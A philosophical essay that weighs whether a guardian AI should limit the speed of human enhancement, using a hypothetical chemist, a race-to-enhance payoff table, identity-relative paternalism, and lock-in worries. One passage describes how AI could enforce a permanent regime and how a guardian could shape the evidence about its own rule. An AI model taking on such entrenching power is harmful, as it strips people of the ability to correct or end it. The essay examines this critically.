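Ruth might choose to go slowly if other people did too. Suppose she and another chemist, Daniel, are competing to run a laboratory. Faster enhancement makes each of them more likely to get the job but also more likely to lose something they value. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for Ruth, and Daniel's position is the same with the names reversed.

| | Daniel goes slowly | Daniel goes fast |
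|---|---|---|
| Ruth goes slowly | 3 | 1 |
| Ruth goes fast | 4 | 2 |

Whatever Daniel does, Ruth does better by going fast, and the same is true for him. So they both go fast and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both went slowly. Telling them about the dangers wouldn't help, because they may already understand them. A rule that bound them both to go slowly would make each of them better off by their own standards.

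Goertzel makes a similar argument about countries. If the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he expects China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. He also thinks government regulators are too slow to keep up, which is partly why he wants an AI to enforce the limits.

Competition could affect what people value as well as how fast they change. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one reader feared severe value drift if uploaded minds could edit themselves freely under economic pressure. An employer would have good reason to pay for an alteration that made Ruth a better chemist, but no reason to pay for one that preserved her affection for her brother. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives examples of social pressure. A religious zealot might make his faith immune to all evidence, and communities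 might expect members to make themselves permanently unable to tolerate some condemned opinion. If a guardian forbade such changes, people who wanted to keep an open mind could refuse them without seeming disloyal.

However, the argument works only where one person's gain is another's loss. If Ruth finds a treatment for her brother's condition, Daniel is no worse off, and the rule would have prevented the treatment. The race also disappears if Ruth cares much more about her brother than about the laboratory, since going slowly might then be better for her whatever Daniel did. And a rule that some people can evade may be worse than none. If Daniel enhanced himself in secret, Ruth would get 1 for obeying the law, instead of the 2 she could have had in an open race.

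### Harm to a later self

John Stuart Mill held that power may be used against someone's will only to prevent harm to others. In *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, the medical ethicist Dominic Wilkinson (2023) uses Parfit's account of identity to question whether the line between self and others is so sharp. In one of his cases, John becomes infatuated in his twenties with a novel whose hero makes decisions by rolling dice. John rolls dice himself and, because of the result, signs a directive refusing resuscitation if his heart ever stops. He soon gives up the dice but never looks at the directive again. At fifty, he collapses at a party. If John's husband refused to call an ambulance because of a dice roll, we would overrule him. Wilkinson thinks we may have similar reason to overrule the young John, because he is only weakly connected to the man who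 collapses at fifty.

Wilkinson holds that the moral reasons against harming someone are just as strong when the victim is one's own distant future self. But a person's self-interested reasons to care about that self weaken as their connections to it weaken, which leaves less reason to defer to their own judgement of what is good for them. He concludes that if others could justifiably stop someone from doing something to another person, they may also stop that person from doing it to a weakly connected future self. He calls this identity-relative paternalism.

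An overnight change could weaken Ruth's connections to her later self. If the change was likely to leave that self tormented or deranged, a guardian could treat it much like an attack on a stranger. But Wilkinson's principle protects the later Ruth's welfare. If she wakes up brilliant, contented and bored by her brother, she has not obviously been harmed, and the principle gives the guardian little reason to interfere. The principle also doesn't favour the slow route, because Ruth at 140 would be weakly connected to Ruth at forty too.

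Wilkinson also sets limits on his principle that could apply to the guardian. We don't force people to donate part of their liver, even to save a brother's life, so he thinks doctors may not force major surgery on a patient for the sake of her future self, though they may refuse her a treatment that would harm that self. By the same reasoning, the guardian could turn down Ruth's application but could not operate on her at fifty to bring back the woman she was at forty. He also suggests that advance directives should lose their binding force if nobody reviews them for long enough, and should then count for about as much as a relative's opinion. Ruth's stored record could lose its authority in the same way.

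He accepts that the principle, oddly, allows more interference with choices that leave a damaged survivor than with choices that kill soon, because a person about to die is still very close to the one who chose. A guardian that relied on it could more easily forbid an alteration that might leave Ruth confused for decades than one that might kill her on the operating table. A reply, *Does identity-relative paternalism prohibit (future) self-sacrifice?* (2023), raises another difficulty in its title. Ruth has spent years looking after her brother, which somewhat reduces her older self's career prospects and savings. A guardian that protected her older self from that sacrifice would undermine the attachment she most wants to keep.

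### Freedom over one's own mind

Mill wrote that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". Wilkinson describes two of Mill's reasons, that people develop by making their own choices and that outsiders often misjudge what is good for someone else. Wilkinson replies that people can also be wrong about their own futures. A guardian with thousands of medical records would surely predict the effects of Ruth's operation better than she could.

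But even if the prediction is correct, Ruth may still be entitled to choose that outcome. Perhaps she is exhausted after years of caring for her brother, and half hopes the operation will make it easier to stop. She could move abroad, and no court would order her to keep visiting him. If the guardian refused the operation so that she would go on loving him, it would hold her to a duty that the law doesn't impose on anyone else.

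The guardian has a better case for intervening when someone uses their freedom to give it up. Once the zealot has made his faith unshakeable, no later version of him can reconsider. A rule against making any belief or desire impossible to revise would take away one choice but protect many later ones. But that rule would restrict irreversible changes rather than fast ones, because the zealot could reach the same condition in a thousand small steps.

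Goertzel admits that his proposal is odious and defends it by comparing it to government, which he also dislikes but thinks necessary. As with government, much would depend on safeguards for minorities. His Nanny would hesitate to do what a strong majority opposed, but that wouldn't protect Ruth if 80% of people wanted her to slow down.

### What waiting costs

Much of the harm from a delay would fall on Ruth's brother. Goertzel considers a case in which people learn how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years but have to wait another 180 because of the Nanny's timetable. He replies that nobody would die in the meantime and that people would be having a pretty good time. This is a good answer if the guardian can cure people. Ruth would lose her main reason for hurrying if it cured her brother, but he would need her help even more if it couldn't.

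MacAskill argues that 10,000 years is negligible for a civilisation that might last for billions. It is 0.001% of a single billion years. That is reasonable for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who will die within the first thirty years.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a long delay might also make people think less well. Groups that misunderstand the world do worse in war, trade and solving practical problems. Without economic growth, people would compete for a fixed supply of resources and might use moral arguments mainly as weapons. The article concludes that reflection should happen alongside growth. Ord's narrower version partly avoids this objection because it leaves most technology alone. A limit on enhancement could too, as long as it left people free to use the minds they had to trade, build and experiment.

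### When a temporary limit becomes permanent

A speed limit can outlast the reasons for it. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for only 10 years but uses them to secure another 20, then uses those to secure another 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". *Persistent Path-Dependence* explains how AI could make such a regime last indefinitely. Its rulers would give an AI the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies in several places and keep reloading the original to check that later versions were still faithful to it. A careful designer would take the same precautions to keep a guardian's values from drifting, but the better they worked, the harder it would be to remove a bad rule.

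The limit would also change the people living under it, so a rule intended to prevent value drift could cause some. The economist Robin Hanson criticised the whole idea of a long reflection in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021; excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*). He argued that many small choices add up within decades to changes that are impractical to reverse, so preventing such changes for centuries would require something like a world government. He expected people to get used to a static world and come to think it ideal, and warned that if ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. A reader of *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* added that people often form their commitments in response to urgent problems, which a protected world would largely lack.

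The best protection is for the limit to expire unless people renew it. If ending the limit takes 90% of voters, slightly more than 10% can keep it in place indefinitely. If renewing it takes 60%, slightly more than 40% can end it. Each renewal should also last no longer than the one before. One reader of *Bootstrapping to viatopia* pointed out that a constitutional convention that binds the world first for a month and then for a year may itself be sliding into lock-in. Another warned that opponents would see a short pause as the start of a very long one. They would have some reason to, since MacAskill hopes a short pause might lead to a very long one.

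Even regular votes might not be enough. A guardian that ran the surveillance and the hospitals would control most of the evidence about whether the limit was working, and it might also be extremely persuasive. It would be safer if the guardian's power to enforce the limit expired on a fixed date and people had to act to restore it. But an expiry date helps only if people are prepared to let the power lapse. Goertzel suggests that if the hard problems remain unsolved after 200 years, one possibility is to launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries.

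### Measuring values, and mistakes that reach everyone

Enforcing a cap also requires a way to measure change. Abilities are easier to test than values, but Ruth's abilities could improve by only 2% a year while her love for her brother disappeared. A cap on changes in values would target the right thing, but the tests would be very inaccurate. Suppose that a yearly test wrongly reports a forbidden change in 5% of people who haven't changed, and that its errors are independent from year to year. After ten years, about 40% of these people would have had at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In a population of ten billion, there could be up to 500 million false alarms a year.

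Ruth's own warning sign of missed visits avoids most of this, but it suits only a limit she sets for herself. Someone with no brother would need different signs, and someone who wanted more solitude might count missed visits as progress.

A single guardian would also make its mistakes everywhere at once. If a thousand towns each chose their own rule, with a 10% chance of a serious mistake, about a hundred would probably get it wrong and the others could learn from them. One guardian with the same 10% chance would most likely get it right for everyone, but if it got it wrong, all thousand towns would suffer and have no unaffected town to compare themselves with. Goertzel replies "Oops" to the worry that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after the Nanny takes over, when nobody can undo it. But he recommends learning how it behaves before giving it much power, and he wants it to stay open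 to the suggestion that it has misunderstood its goals.

A more cautious guardian could enforce only a minimum everywhere, such as a temporary ban on large irreversible leaps, and let each town decide the rest. Yudkowsky's preference for "stop" over "go" somewhat supports this arrangement. But if rapid enhancement brought great power, the most permissive town could soon dominate the careful ones, which would have to copy it or submit. The more power speed brings, the less the guardian can let towns differ, and the more damage it does if its one rule is wrong.
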